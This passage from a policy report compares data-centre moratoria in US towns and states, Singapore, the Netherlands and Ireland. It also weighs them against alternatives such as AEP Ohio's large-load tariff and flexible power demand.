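Congress could override local moratoria by passing a law that expressly forbids them. It passed a similar law for telecommunications in 1996, which stops local governments from prohibiting telecoms services. In 2018 the FCC used that law to declare local moratoria on building telecoms networks unlawful. No equivalent law protects data centres.

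### Local pauses, ballots and polls

The University of Virginia's DIGS Lab, which studies the governance of digital infrastructure, counted more than 300 local pauses in early November. Local governments passed 73 in June, 66 in July and 57 in August, but only 28 in September. Many of the pauses are due to expire between December 2026 and the summer of 2027.

Other counts are lower because they cover different things. Bommarito found 222 moratoria by April, about 207 of them covering data centres, though his list includes some that governments had only proposed. In August the National League of Cities knew of at least 76 local governments that had attempted a moratorium or ban, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). The DIGS figure is the most recent and best documented. None of these counts shows how many pauses would survive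 in court.

Some of these places had no project to stop. Boise, Idaho, approved a pause in November although it had no applications for "mega data centers", Greenwood reported. Acting early lowers the legal risk because no developer has yet spent money on a site, but it also makes it harder for a town to know which problems its rules should address.

Of the 47 ballot measures mentioned earlier, voters approved 33 of the 34 that restricted data centres and rejected all 13 that supported them, according to Ballotpedia's latest count, which Hunter cites. Hunter dates all 47 to the midterm elections on 3 November, but 47 appears to be the total for the year. In *Data Centers on the Ballot*, Montminy (2026) counts 41 measures in 10 states that day and six earlier in the year. Voters chose the more restrictive outcome in 40 of the 41 measures on 3 November.

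Some of these votes are only advisory. Of the 50 measures that Montminy lists for the year, including three due in December, 24 were bans or moratoria and 10 were advisory questions. The rest concerned particular projects or rules for approving them. Most of the measures reached the ballot through citizens' petitions. No state voted on a statewide measure. In Ohio, supporters of a constitutional amendment to ban data centres above 25 MW did not collect the 413,487 signatures they needed by July.

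A national poll avoids the bias of counting only places where opponents had organised. In a Gallup survey in March, 71% of US adults opposed building AI data centres in their area, and 48% strongly opposed it. This is good evidence that developers will meet resistance almost anywhere, but weaker evidence of support for a statewide or national halt, because people may object to a data centre near their homes and accept one elsewhere.

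### Three state texts compared

Maine's legislature was the first to pass a statewide moratorium on large data centres. The bill, LD 307, passed on 14 April 2026 by 79 votes to 62 in the House and 21 to 13 in the Senate (Volcovici and Soni, 2026, *Maine Legislature Approves First State Moratorium on Big Data Centers*). Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on 24 April.

In its final form, Maine's pause would have ended on 1 November 2027, according to the Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "A" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307* and a statement by the Maine House Democrats. Volcovici and Soni give October 2027, which probably comes from an earlier draft. In March, Portland Press Herald's *No more Maine data centers for now, lawmakers say* (2026) described a pause that would end 90 days after the next legislative session, probably around October 2027.

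New York's legislature passed its own bill, the *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (New York State Senate, 2026), in June. Governor Kathy Hochul's office said the bill was complex and needed more work, and on 14 July she issued Executive Order 62 instead. *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the bill was still awaiting her decision on 2 September. News outlets do not appear to have reported a signature or veto by early December.

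The order's terms in the table come from the law firms Foley & Lardner and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026), and from the government-technology site MeriTalk SLG.

| Term | Maine's bill | New York's bill | New York's Executive Order 62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 20 MW of load | 20 MW of peak demand | 50 MW that the site uses or could use |
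| What stops | All state and local approvals, and the acceptance of applications | State environmental approvals | Discretionary state environmental permits |
| Projects under way | No exemption | Exempt if construction has begun | Exempt if the state had a complete application before 14 July 2026 |
| Expansions | Not mentioned | Changes to existing permits exempt | Covered |
| Exempt uses | None | Research sites that public research institutions control | Manufacturing, medical care, education and some research |
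| Study | Council report by 1 February 2027 | Environmental report within 18 months | Environmental review with a public hearing |
| End | 1 November 2027 | One year after taking effect | When the review is finished, with no fixed date |
| Status | Vetoed | No reported decision | In force |

The next table applies these texts to two new projects, one of 30 MW and one of 200 MW. Each needs a rezoning from its town and a discretionary state air permit for its generators, and neither has applied for anything yet.

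| Project | Maine's bill | New York's bill | Executive Order 62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 MW | Nobody may accept its applications until 1 November 2027 | The town may approve it, but the state permit waits for up to a year | Not affected |
| 200 MW | The same | The same | The town may approve it, but the state permit waits until the review ends |

The 30 MW project shows how much the threshold matters. A developer in Maine planned a data centre of similar size at the former Loring Air Force Base, with 24 MW of new supply and 2 MW already in the building, according to The County's *Maine’s proposed data center ban could restrict facility planned at Loring*. At 26 MW, it would have been over the limit in Maine's bill but far below the one in New York's order.

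A few changes to the 200 MW project would alter its treatment:

- If the state already had its complete application before 14 July, Executive Order 62 would let it proceed. New York's bill would still stop it unless construction had begun.
- If it needed no discretionary state environmental permit, the order would not affect it at all, because towns in New York remain free to approve data centres. Maine's bill would stop it by freezing the town's approval.
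- If its main purpose were education, it would be exempt from the order but not from Maine's bill.
- If the developer split it into eleven buildings of 18 MW, it might escape Maine's bill, which defines a data centre as a "facility" and does not add up the buildings on a site. New York's bill counts everything under common control on one site.

### Size, stage and exemptions

A low threshold protects small towns, where a project well below 50 MW can cause water or power shortages. By the water figures given earlier, a 30 MW site with evaporative cooling could need 150,000 to 750,000 gallons on the hottest day, or up to nine tenths of what a small utility has to spare on average. A high threshold avoids delaying smaller projects for local businesses and hospitals, but it encourages developers to design projects just below it. Whatever the threshold, the text should specify whether it includes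 cooling and power generated on site. New York's order does this better than Maine's bill because it covers what a site "can consume".

A moratorium must also specify which stage of permitting it pauses. If officials stop accepting applications, they can spend their time on new rules, and developers cannot gain rights by filing early, but every project starts from the beginning when the pause ends. New York's order lets the state accept and hold applications, which should shorten the wait afterwards, though Thompson Hine warns that delayed projects could crowd the queues for grid connections.

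A moratorium that leaves out expansions allows existing data centres to keep growing, sometimes by more than a new one would add. One that includes every alteration could stop an owner from installing quieter fans or more efficient cooling. Covering only expansions that add more than a set load avoids both problems. New York's bill applies its rules on community benefits to expansions that add at least 20 MW, but it sets no such threshold for its moratorium.

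Maine's bill failed because it lacked an exemption. Governor Janet Mills said she supported a temporary moratorium and would have signed the bill if it had exempted a $550 million data centre at a closed paper mill in Jay. According to her office's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, the project already had several permits and would create more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. News From The States reported that lawmakers had tried to add an exemption process with Jay and another project in Sanford in mind. The bill had won 56% of the votes in the House and 62% in the Senate, short of the two thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto.

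The case for exempting Jay was strong because the town wanted the project and had worked on it for two years. But naming one project in a law invites others to claim that the state has treated them unfairly. A safer exemption would set conditions that any project could meet, such as reusing an industrial site, having the host town's approval and paying for its own grid connection.

### Length, study and ending

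One year is the most common length among the 126 local pauses whose terms the DIGS Lab has reviewed. Supporters such as the AI Now Institute recommend at least 180 days so that residents have time to take part (*Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)*). A town that only needs a noise limit can finish sooner, while a state that must study its whole grid may need more than a year. Longer pauses carry more legal risk and cost developers more.

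Maine's bill had the most sensible timetable. Its council of officials, utilities and other groups would have reported nine months before the pause ended, giving legislators a session to act. New York's bill puts the dates in the wrong order, because its final environmental report could arrive 18 months after the bill becomes law, six months after the state may start issuing permits again. However, the bill's other rules, including separate electricity rates for large data centres, do not depend on that report.

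New York's order avoids this gap by ending only when the review is complete, but officials can prolong the pause by working slowly. The order does set some nearer deadlines. Within 60 days the state had to publish guidance for towns negotiating with developers and form a group on grid connections, and within 12 months the environmental department must report on whether water rules need to change.

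Bills in other states include other ways to end a pause. Stateside's *The Rise of Data Center Moratoria* (2026) counted 14 states where legislators had introduced a moratorium bill. The table gives examples from a Reuters list in Carrier Management.

| State bill | What it would stop | When it would end |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia HB 1012 | Local permits | 1 March 2027 |
| South Carolina H 5286 | State and local permits and incentives | 1 January 2028 |
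| Oklahoma SB 1488 | Construction | 1 November 2029 |
| Vermont S 205 | New data centres | July 2030 |
| Minnesota SF 4298 | State and local permits | A year after the utility regulator reports |
| Wisconsin LRB-6377/1 | Operation of data centres | When the legislature passes rules |

A fixed end date gives developers certainty and officials a deadline. Tying the end to a report or a new law ensures that rules exist before building resumes, but the pause can become a ban if nobody acts. Under Wisconsin's bill, the halt would continue indefinitely if the legislature could not agree on rules.

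Combining the two methods in an "earlier of" clause works better. The pause then ends on a fixed date or when permanent rules take effect, whichever comes first. Mason used such a clause and lifted its 90-day pause after less than five weeks, when it adopted its first data-centre rules. A state's clause could also require the legislature to vote on any extension.

### Common drafting mistakes

Many local pauses omit basic terms. Bommarito analysed 348 moratorium texts, most about data centres but some about solar farms and batteries. Of these, 59% did not define what they covered, 77% contained no exemptions, and only about one in five gave the detailed reasons that courts expect. Without a definition, a pause on "data centres" could apply to a hospital's server room, or a developer could argue that it does not cover an AI "technology campus".

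If an ordinance gives as its purpose only that data centres raise concerns, officials cannot later show which question they are studying or when they have answered it. A better text might say that the town's code has no night-time noise limit and its water utility has not calculated its spare capacity, and that the pause will last until the limit is set and the calculation is done. About 36% of the texts did not state that the government would study anything.

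Some moratoria promise a study but provide little money for it. Maine's bill set aside $95,000, less than 0.02% of the cost of the Jay project, for outside technical help and the council's meetings. The council was to assess electricity demand, bills, water, emissions and land use across the state. Agencies would have contributed staff time, but one substantial grid study could have used up the whole budget. Charging developers a fee for the study would spare taxpayers the cost, but the government should choose the consultants.

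Using the wrong legal form can also void a pause. In many states a council must suspend its zoning rules by ordinance, with the required notice and hearing. A South Carolina court struck down a pause on building permits because the council had adopted it by a simple motion. Georgia's courts, however, allow counties to use resolutions.

Repeated extensions carry the greatest legal risk. DeKalb County, Georgia, began with a 100-day pause in July 2025 and extended it several times, most recently to June 2026. Local governments have extended at least 25 of the pauses the DIGS Lab reviewed. An extension can be reasonable, because studies run late and councils disagree. But judges may treat a series of them as a permanent ban that never went through the normal procedure for changing zoning, especially if officials have little work to show.

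Some state laws guard against this. North Carolina forbids an extension unless the local government has taken all reasonable steps to solve the problem, and California requires a written progress report ten days before a pause expires. A town elsewhere could write the same conditions into its ordinance. It could also require a draft of the permanent rules halfway through the pause, so that residents and developers can see whether the work is on schedule.

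## Reading the evidence from pauses already tried

Most of the pauses now in force in the United States are too recent to judge, but there are older ones abroad. Singapore and the neighbouring Dutch municipalities of Amsterdam and Haarlemmermeer stopped new data centres in 2019. Ireland's energy regulator all but stopped new grid connections for them around Dublin in 2021. All of these governments have since brought in new rules, and their experience is the best available evidence of what a pause does.

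### What a fair test needs

Comparing a city's capacity before and after a pause can mislead, because sites that already have permits keep opening. The effect of a pause is the difference between what companies built and what they would have built without it. Researchers have to estimate the latter from the earlier rate of approvals or from forecasts.

A fair test also measures displacement by tracking what happened to the projects that did not go ahead. Finally, it includes checking which rules came out of the pause and whether officials could have written them while building continued.

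### Singapore and Johor

Singapore's pause needed no new law because the government controls the industrial land that data centres use. In 2019 it told the industry that it would release no more state land for data centres and would stop their development on existing state land. The Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021) attributes the pause to a rise in approvals. Officials had approved 14 data centres with 768 MW of IT power in five years, compared with 307 MW in the previous five.

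During Singapore's pause, companies could still build sites that officials had already authorised, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Singapore selects Equinix, Microsoft, AirTrunk and GDS for 80MW data center trial*. Singapore had about 1,000 MW of data centres at the time, which used some 7% of its electricity, Mingtiandi's *Singapore confirms data centre permit process will kick off next quarter* reported. By February 2026 it had more than 1,400 MW, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *MDDI's Response to PQ on Data on Total Number and Load Capacity* (2026). The government's competitive process had awarded only about 80 MW by then, so most of the growth must have come from earlier approvals and upgrades.

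Since Singapore's pause ended in 2022, operators have had to compete for a fixed amount of capacity. In 2023 four companies won a combined 80 MW from more than 20 proposals (Economic Development Board (EDB), *Four data centre proposals selected as part of pilot Data Centre*, 2023). In August 2026 four operators won 50 MW each, again from more than 20 proposals (EDB, *Four data centre proposals selected as part of second data centre*, 2026). These awards bring average approvals since 2019 to 40 MW a year, down from about 154 MW a year before the pause.

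EDB's *Launch of second Data Centre* (2025) sets demanding conditions. The whole site may use no more than 1.25 times as much electricity as its computers, and at least half of its power must come from listed green sources such as biomethane, low-carbon hydrogen or solar panels built into walls. New capacity has been slow to arrive. Equinix, one of the 2023 winners, plans to open its site by the end of 2026 (Koh, 2026, *Singapore approves 200MW data centre expansion with green energy*), seven years after the pause began.

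Meanwhile, data centres boomed in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. Estimates of the boom's size vary widely, depending on whether they count working data centres or planned ones.

| Date | What the figure counts | MW |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Johor, operating, under construction and planned | nearly 1,600 |
| 2024 | Johor, existing data centres | 397 |
| Early 2025 | Johor, total capacity of 11 projects | 2,248 |
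| December 2024 | All of Malaysia, power in use | 435 |
| July 2026 | Johor, operating | 1,110 |
| July 2026 | Johor, still to come | 8,542 |

The 2023 figure comes from *Data Centres in Johor* (2024) by DC Byte, a market researcher, and the 2024 figure for existing sites from *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026) by AMRO, a regional economic research office. The Star's *Data centres in Malaysia use 434.5 megawatts, says Tengku Zafrul* (2025) reports the government's figures for the 11 projects and for power in use. The 2026 figures are from Knight Frank, a property consultancy, as reported in The Edge Malaysia's *Johor leads Asia-Pacific data centre pipeline* (2026). Plans can run far ahead of use. By the government's figures, Johor's 11 projects had five times the capacity that all the data centres in Malaysia were using.

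AMRO says Singapore's ban helped bring investment to Johor, which had almost no data centres in 2020. It lists other attractions, including the lowest electricity prices among South-East Asia's five main economies, plentiful water, and a position that suits both American and Chinese companies.

By a rough calculation, Singapore could have caused only part of Johor's growth. If officials had kept approving 154 MW a year for the seven years from 2019, they would have approved nearly 1,100 MW, about 800 MW more than the 280 MW they awarded. Even if all of that 800 MW had gone to Johor and opened by July 2026, it would account for less than three quarters of Johor's 1,110 MW. The true share is probably much lower, because Singapore was short of land and power and could hardly have kept up its earlier pace.

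Johor also added most of its capacity after Singapore's pause ended. AMRO notes that Singapore's new system may suit some smaller operators but is less practical for the largest cloud companies. The tight limit Singapore set after the three-year pause has therefore probably moved more computing elsewhere than the pause did.

Johor then began to set its own limits, rejecting about 30% of the data-centre applications it received between June and October 2024, mostly because operators had not shown that they would use resources sustainably. In February 2026 Malaysia's prime minister said the country had restricted new data centres with no link to AI, according to Luqman Amin (2026), in *Non-AI data centre investments curbed over water, energy concerns*.

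### Amsterdam and Haarlemmermeer

A Dutch municipality can hold up building plans by declaring that it is preparing a new zoning plan. Haarlemmermeer, which includes Schiphol airport, did this on 11 July 2019, for one year. *Voorbereidingsbesluit Datacenters* (Gemeente Haarlemmermeer, 2019) gave the aim as putting data centres "on hold" ahead of a new policy, and noted that Amsterdam was doing the same. Both municipalities published draft rules in July 2020, as the year was ending, according to *The future of data centers in the Amsterdam Metropolitan Area* by the Dutch Data Center Association, an industry group. Haarlemmermeer adopted its rules that October and Amsterdam in December.

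The new rules let data centres grow, but only in certain places and up to a limit. Haarlemmermeer allowed 550 megavolt-amperes (MVA, roughly equal to megawatts) of growth by 2030, according to the law firm Stibbe's *Increasing control of data centre locations*, and Amsterdam allowed 670 MVA. Haarlemmermeer also required any data centre larger than 80 MVA to build its own high-voltage substation, and Amsterdam required operators to use their waste heat.

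The two limits added up to 1,220 MVA, about half of the 2,500 MVA in the middle forecast for the region by Buck Consultants International and CE Delft (2020). The consultants thought about 60% of the demand came from data centres that needed to be close to the region's internet exchanges, so the limits left room for most of these and sent many of the others elsewhere.

Amsterdam's limit was probably too loose to matter. According to the city's current policy (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2026), the total power that data centres had contracted for from the local grid operator rose from 60 MW in 2010 to 150 MW in 2024, or about 6 MW a year. The limit allowed 67 MW a year. The figures are not fully comparable, because a connection is usually larger than the power a customer contracts for, and some data centres can connect directly to the national grid. Still, the gap suggests that a limit based on the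 industry's expected growth may hardly restrict building.

The grid filled up anyway. In October 2023 the national grid operator, TenneT, said its high-voltage network in the province was full, and large customers cannot expect new connections until about 2032. Amsterdam froze data centres again that November, less than three years after adopting its first rules. According to the official notice (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023), projects already under way could have up to 350 MVA of connections. Under its current "no, unless" policy, the city accepts a new large data centre only in exceptional cases, most of which must have started the process before 28 December 2023.

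Haarlemmermeer's limit was tighter. By January 2025 it had permitted 277.5 MVA and was considering applications for another 396.3 MVA, according to Gemeente Haarlemmermeer's *Beschikbare ontwikkelruimte voor datacenters* (2025). Together these exceed the 550 MVA limit by about a fifth, so the municipality will have to reject some projects. It publishes the permits and applications in one list, so residents and developers can check how much room is left.

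Gemeente Haarlemmermeer (2020) warned in its policy that data centres would move abroad if the region did not meet at least part of the demand. There seems to be no official count of how many did. Data centres across the Netherlands received 2.7 terawatt-hours from the grid in 2019 (Statistics Netherlands, *Electricity supplied to data centres, 2017-2019*) and used 5.1 terawatt-hours in 2024 (Statistics Netherlands, *Data centres consume 4.6 percent of the Netherlands’ electricity*). Growth in their electricity use slowed from about 30% a year before the pause to 14% a year after it. But the later growth started from a much larger base, and many other things changed, so the pause may have caused little of the slowdown.

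### Dublin's grid-connection limits

In November 2021 Ireland's energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), told grid operators to offer a data centre a connection only if this was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. Ireland never declared a moratorium, which the regulator considered inappropriate and contrary to government policy, but the criteria were so strict that they had the effect of one, according to the law firm William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*.

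Electricity use by data centres in Ireland kept rising during the limits on new connections, because those already connected could draw more power under their existing contracts. The Central Statistics Office put their share of the country's metered electricity at 14% in 2021. The law firm Philip Lee's *Re-balancing the digital bargain* puts it at about 22% of national use by the time the limits ended, and roughly half of metered use in the Dublin and Meath region. A rule on new connections cannot quickly reduce the load that a grid already serves.

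Ireland's new policy of 12 December 2025 replaces the 2021 direction and covers all new applications, according to Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025). DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) sets out the tests for data centres that draw more than 10 MVA from the grid. They must provide new generation, on site or nearby, that can run when needed, and add enough renewable generation to meet at least 80% of their annual demand. Grid operators must also consider whether the local network is short of power.

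A data centre that meets these tests would supply electricity to homes and businesses as well as using it (The Irish Times, *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market*, 2025). The rules may be so expensive to meet that few companies apply, but this won't be clear for some years. There seems to be no official count of where the projects refused since 2021 went.

### Blocked and delayed projects in the United States

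The best-known American totals for contested data centre investment come from Data Center Watch, a research project run by the AI security company 10a Labs. The project finds contested data centres through public sources, such as news coverage and local records, and adds up the investment that developers announced. In 2025 it reported that $64 billion of projects had been delayed or cancelled amid local opposition by March of that year, and $98 billion in the following three months. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) offered the project's report for the first quarter of 2026 for sale, which makes its latest figures harder for outsiders to check.

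These totals are good evidence that opposition has spread, but they overstate how much computing it has prevented. Of the first $64 billion, $46 billion was for projects that were only delayed. Projects that faced local opposition may also have stalled for other reasons, such as a lack of power or money. And if one county turns a developer away and the developer builds in the next, the total still includes the first site.

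The dollar figures are also hard to convert into capacity. At the costs used earlier, a gigawatt costs about $14 billion without its computers and $40 billion with them. The $98 billion could represent from 2.5 GW to 7 GW, depending on what each developer included in its announcement.

New York has paused state permits for the largest data centres, but it has few of them. Inside Climate News reported that four hyperscale data centres were operating there when the order came out in July 2026, and that developers had applied to build 39 more. The whole New York–New Jersey market had 657 MW operating at the end of 2025, compared with 11,275 MW in Virginia. Projects waiting for grid connections in New York total more than 12 GW, about 18 times the size of that market, so developers will probably never build most of them. The order also exempts projects whose applications were already complete,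 so it delays fewer projects than are in the queue. Data centres take one to three years to build, so any effect on capacity will not appear until 2027 at the earliest.

Few local pauses in the United States have ended, and the known results are mixed. Stateline's *Temporarily banning data centers draws more interest from state, local officials* (2026) lists some of the earliest, including a one-year ban that St. Charles, Missouri, adopted in August 2025 and suspensions in three Indiana counties that year. No tracker appears to have recorded what these places did when their pauses ended. Of the cases described earlier, Mason, Michigan, repealed the rules that its pause produced, DeKalb County, Georgia, repeatedly extended its pause, and the utility AEP Ohio resumed connections on new terms. Researchers could help most by recording what each council has adopted as the remaining pauses expire.

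### Do pauses produce better rules?

The foreign cases show that pauses can lead to new rules. Haarlemmermeer took 15 months, Singapore three years and Ireland four. Haarlemmermeer's pause had a legal time limit, which may be why it finished sooner.

It is less certain that the pause made the rules better. Singapore's pause gave officials time to consult the industry, and the Ministry of Communications and Information's *MCI's response to PQ on advancements in Data Centre efficiency* (2024) says the pause led to the competitive system. But when asked which advances in efficiency Singapore's companies and research institutes had made during the pause, the ministry named none. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *MDDI's Response to PQ on Future Data Centre Capacity Plans* (2026) says that standards for all data centres, old and new, are only now before parliament.

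Governments can also write rules without stopping construction. Malaysia issued national planning guidelines in November 2024 and efficiency guidelines a month later, during its boom. Maine's governor vetoed a moratorium, but the state still ended its tax incentives for data centres and set up an advisory council, Data Center Watch reports. A threatened pause may therefore achieve some of what a real one does. The strongest argument for an actual pause is that it stops developers from gaining rights to build under the old rules.

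### Do pauses just move building elsewhere?

The only good measurement of displacement comes from Johor, and it suggests that Singapore's limits moved hundreds of megawatts at most, which is still a lot compared with the 280 MW Singapore has awarded since 2019. Singapore may still have gained, because it remained a regional hub and some of the operators that won capacity in 2023 planned to link their Singapore sites to data centres abroad. But Singapore and Johor together now have more than twice the capacity that Singapore had during the pause, so anyone who hoped to limit the world's computing gained little.

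Displacement is likely to be greater between American counties than between countries, because a developer can keep the same utility, laws and workforce. No one has yet measured this. xAI's move from Memphis to Southaven shows displacement can happen, but it is a single example.

### Do pauses lower electricity bills?

No evidence shows that these pauses lowered household bills. Simply comparing prices before and after would be useless in Ireland or the Netherlands, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine sent gas prices soaring in 2022.

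The claim that pauses lower electricity bills is based on reasoning, not results. The closest evidence is Amsterdam's estimate that limiting data centres could make three new substations unnecessary. The city values this mainly because it would free at least 21,000 square metres of land for uses such as housing, and it does not estimate the effect on bills. Not building the substations should save other customers money if data centres would not have paid for them in full.

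### Do pauses cost jobs?

A pause must delay some construction work, and opponents are right that builders lose most. AMRO finds that a data centre creates most of its jobs before it opens and typically employs 30 to 50 permanent staff once it is running. Singapore approved about three data centres a year before its pause. If the pause prevented eight or nine from opening, Singapore would have lost about 250 to 450 permanent jobs, in an economy with more than three million workers.

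Dutch figures point the same way. Haarlemmermeer's 2020 policy cites research that found 2,400 data-centre jobs in the Amsterdam region and expected 1,300 more within five years, or about 260 a year. A one-year pause would at worst have delayed roughly that many permanent jobs. (A separate study for Haarlemmermeer put the whole industry's jobs in that municipality alone at 5,000 to 7,000, which probably includes suppliers and related businesses.)

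These are estimates of jobs that might have existed, and nobody appears to have measured the jobs lost in any of these pauses. Mark McManus, the union leader who objected to New York's pause, gave no number in the remarks Inside Climate News published. To find one, someone would have to count the projects that stopped because of the order, then subtract those that only started later or whose workers found other building jobs.

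## Comparing a moratorium with conditions on building

A moratorium stops every project it covers, while a condition targets one harm and lets building continue. Conditions cost developers and construction workers less, but they work only if officials can write them in time and enforce them. The table lists the most direct measure against each harm.

| Harm | Measure | Example | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
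| Other customers pay for lines that nobody uses | Large-load tariff | AEP Ohio, since July 2025 | Developers signed for 19% of the power they had asked about |
| Power plants run short at peak times | Flexible demand, or new generation that the developer pays for | Ireland, since December 2025 | Too early to judge |
| Pollution from on-site turbines | Catalytic exhaust cleaning (SCR) and monitoring | xAI's 2025 permit in Memphis | Permit covers 15 turbines |
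| Noise | Distance and night-time limits | Fairfax County, Virginia, since 2024 | No known measurements |
| Strain on the water supply | Cap on peak-day withdrawal, or supply in stages | A data centre in Indiana | Full supply must wait until 2031 |
| Lost tax revenue | Ending exemptions | Maine, 2026 | Too early to judge |
| Broken promises | Financial guarantee | Perry, Ohio, November 2026 | Too early to judge |

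None of these measures would do much to slow AI, so people with that aim need a halt or limits on AI developers.

### How AEP Ohio's tariff works

The best-documented large-load tariff is from AEP Ohio, the utility that serves Columbus, and applies to new data centres and expansions of 25 MW or more. The terms in AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* would affect a 100 MW project as follows.

The developer must control the site and pay $100,000 for a study. It then has 60 days to sign. If it later cancels, or delays by more than a year, it must repay everything AEP Ohio has spent on the connection. Once connected, it has up to four years to reach full load and must then stay for eight more. During those eight years it pays for at least 82.5 MW every month, even if it uses nothing. Larger sites pay for at least 85% of the capacity in their contract. The old tariff required them to pay for at most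 65%, according to the law firm Vorys.

At an illustrative charge of $10 per kilowatt per month, the minimum payments would total about $106 million over 12 years. A developer without both a strong credit rating and large cash reserves must put up half, or $53 million, when it signs. That is about 2% of the price of the computers, so it should not deter a company that intends to build, but it would deter most speculators who hold only an option on land. A customer can leave after five years at full load by paying three more years of minimum charges, which it would have owed anyway.

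In the earlier example of a data centre that never opened, a household's monthly bill rose from $100 to $112. If the developer had to cover 85% of the cost of the new lines and plant, the bill would be $101.80, and at 65% it would be $104.20. The protection ends after 12 years, though, long before customers have paid off the line.

AEP Ohio's tariff covers lines, not power plants, because Ohio customers can buy their electricity from competing suppliers. It therefore does little about the high capacity prices in PJM. In a related decision in August 2026, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) required data centres that want to return to AEP Ohio's default electricity service to give 180 days' notice. The utility will buy their power separately and charge them the whole cost (PUCO, 2026).

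### What happened to demand in Ohio

Before AEP Ohio's data centre tariff, 50 customers had asked the utility for a total of 30,000 MW, about three times New York City's peak demand (Tomich, 2026, *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*). Projects totalling about 13,000 MW paid for a study, and projects totalling only 5,642 MW signed contracts, 81% less than customers had originally requested (Marietta Times, 2026, *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*).

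Part of the fall is probably due to an inflated starting figure. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, whose members use a lot of power, says AEP Ohio never used 30,000 MW for planning and has not lowered the forecast it gives PJM. The association's *Utility spin is cheap. The consequences are not* (2026) adds that PUCO staff found the utility had counted some data-centre demand more than once. The association has asked the Ohio Supreme Court to overturn the tariff, so it has reasons to play down the results. But the tariff was meant to solve the problem of inflated requests, and asking for money did separate serious developers from the rest. The figures do not show whether household bills fell or where the other projects went.

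In the court case, the manufacturers argue that a utility should not single out one industry. The state office that represents households filed a brief defending the tariff in March 2026, according to Scioto Post's *Battle at the Supreme Court* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

Similar tariffs have spread quickly. By the end of March 2026, 60 utilities had 51 approved tariffs and service rules for large customers and 26 proposed ones, according to NC Clean Energy Technology Center's *U.S. Data Center Gold Rush Drives Surge in New Utility Tariffs* (2026). Utility Dive reported that researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that the average minimum contract had grown from five years in tariffs proposed before 2025 to 12 years in later ones. The shortest contract in the report, in Louisiana, lasts five years, and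 the longest, proposed by El Paso Electric, would last 20.

Some newer tariffs also have a "hold harmless" clause, which makes the customer pay the difference if the utility collects less from it than it costs to serve. Minimum payments may not cover that difference. In the earlier example of a data centre that added $180 million a year in costs but paid only $120 million, the clause would make it pay the missing $60 million. However, it is hard to agree on which costs the data centre caused.

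### Company pledges

In the Ratepayer Protection Pledge of March 2026, large technology companies promised the White House that they would pay for the power and grid upgrades their data centres need. The pledge is voluntary, so a household whose bill rises cannot enforce it in court. The promise becomes binding only where a tariff, permit or contract includes it.

Companies have resisted such binding terms. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed the settlement that created AEP Ohio's tariff and proposed one that would have moved more costs to households, according to Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026). They did so before the pledge, so their position may have changed. A legislator can test whether a company's position has changed by asking it to support a tariff that puts its pledge into writing.

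Donations are a poor substitute for conditions on building. Shillcock (2026) reported in *Few Ohioans facing higher electric bills will benefit* that five data-centre companies gave $8.4 million to help AEP Ohio customers with their bills, enough for about 21,000 people. The utility has about 1.5 million customers.

### Self-supply and its pollution

A data centre that generates all its own power needs no new power lines and does not add to the demand that raises PJM's capacity prices. But if it relies on the grid when its generators fail, the utility must still keep capacity ready for it. AEP Ohio therefore requires sites with their own generators to have equipment that cuts their load immediately if a generator stops.

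Self-supply often pollutes the local air. As xAI's turbines in Southaven showed, a rule that encourages self-supply without limiting emissions can protect other customers from higher electricity bills but harm the health of people living nearby.

Fuel cells make electricity from natural gas without burning it, so they emit very little nitrogen oxide, though they still emit carbon dioxide. According to WYSU (2025), AEP Ohio planned to install them for Amazon and the data-centre company Cologix until the grid could meet the companies' full demand, which AEP Ohio expected to take seven to ten years. The companies would pay for the fuel cells through contracts lasting six years for Amazon and 15 years for Cologix. Amazon's contract may need extending because it is shorter than the expected wait.

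### Using less power for a few hours

Grid operators must have enough power plants for the hour of highest demand, so some plants stand idle for most of the year. Suppose a grid can serve a peak of 10,000 MW, and demand exceeds 9,700 MW in only 30 hours a year. A 300 MW data centre that disconnects during those hours never pushes demand above 10,000 MW, so the grid needs no new power plant for it. The data centre is disconnected for about 0.3% of the year.

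Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Load Growth*, applied this idea to 22 grid areas that serve 95% of US peak demand. They added a constant load to each area's hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 and calculated how much of the total would have exceeded past seasonal peaks. They found room for 76 GW of new load if the new customers gave up 0.25% of their yearly energy, and 126 GW if they gave up 1%. At 0.25%, customers would have to cut back in about 85 hours a year, for 1.7 hours at a time on average. In nearly 90% of those hours, they could keep at least half their load running. The study did not model transmission limits.

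Johnson, Blanford and Bistline (2026), in *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom*, also found that data centres would have to give up little energy. If 50 GW were added in the best locations, the new data centres would lose less than 0.1% of their yearly energy, over no more than 20 hours in any region. But in 14 of the 16 regions they would have to cut more than 90% of their load in at least one of those hours. That is far more than the 25% that one working AI data centre has shown it can cut for three hours.

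Both findings can be true, because Norris and colleagues describe typical hours and Johnson and colleagues describe the worst hour. The worst hour matters more to anyone writing a contract. Limiting cuts to 0.25% of yearly energy could mean 22 hours of complete shutdown or 175 hours with an eighth of the load switched off. The contract should therefore state how deep the cuts can be, how many hours they can total and how long each can last.

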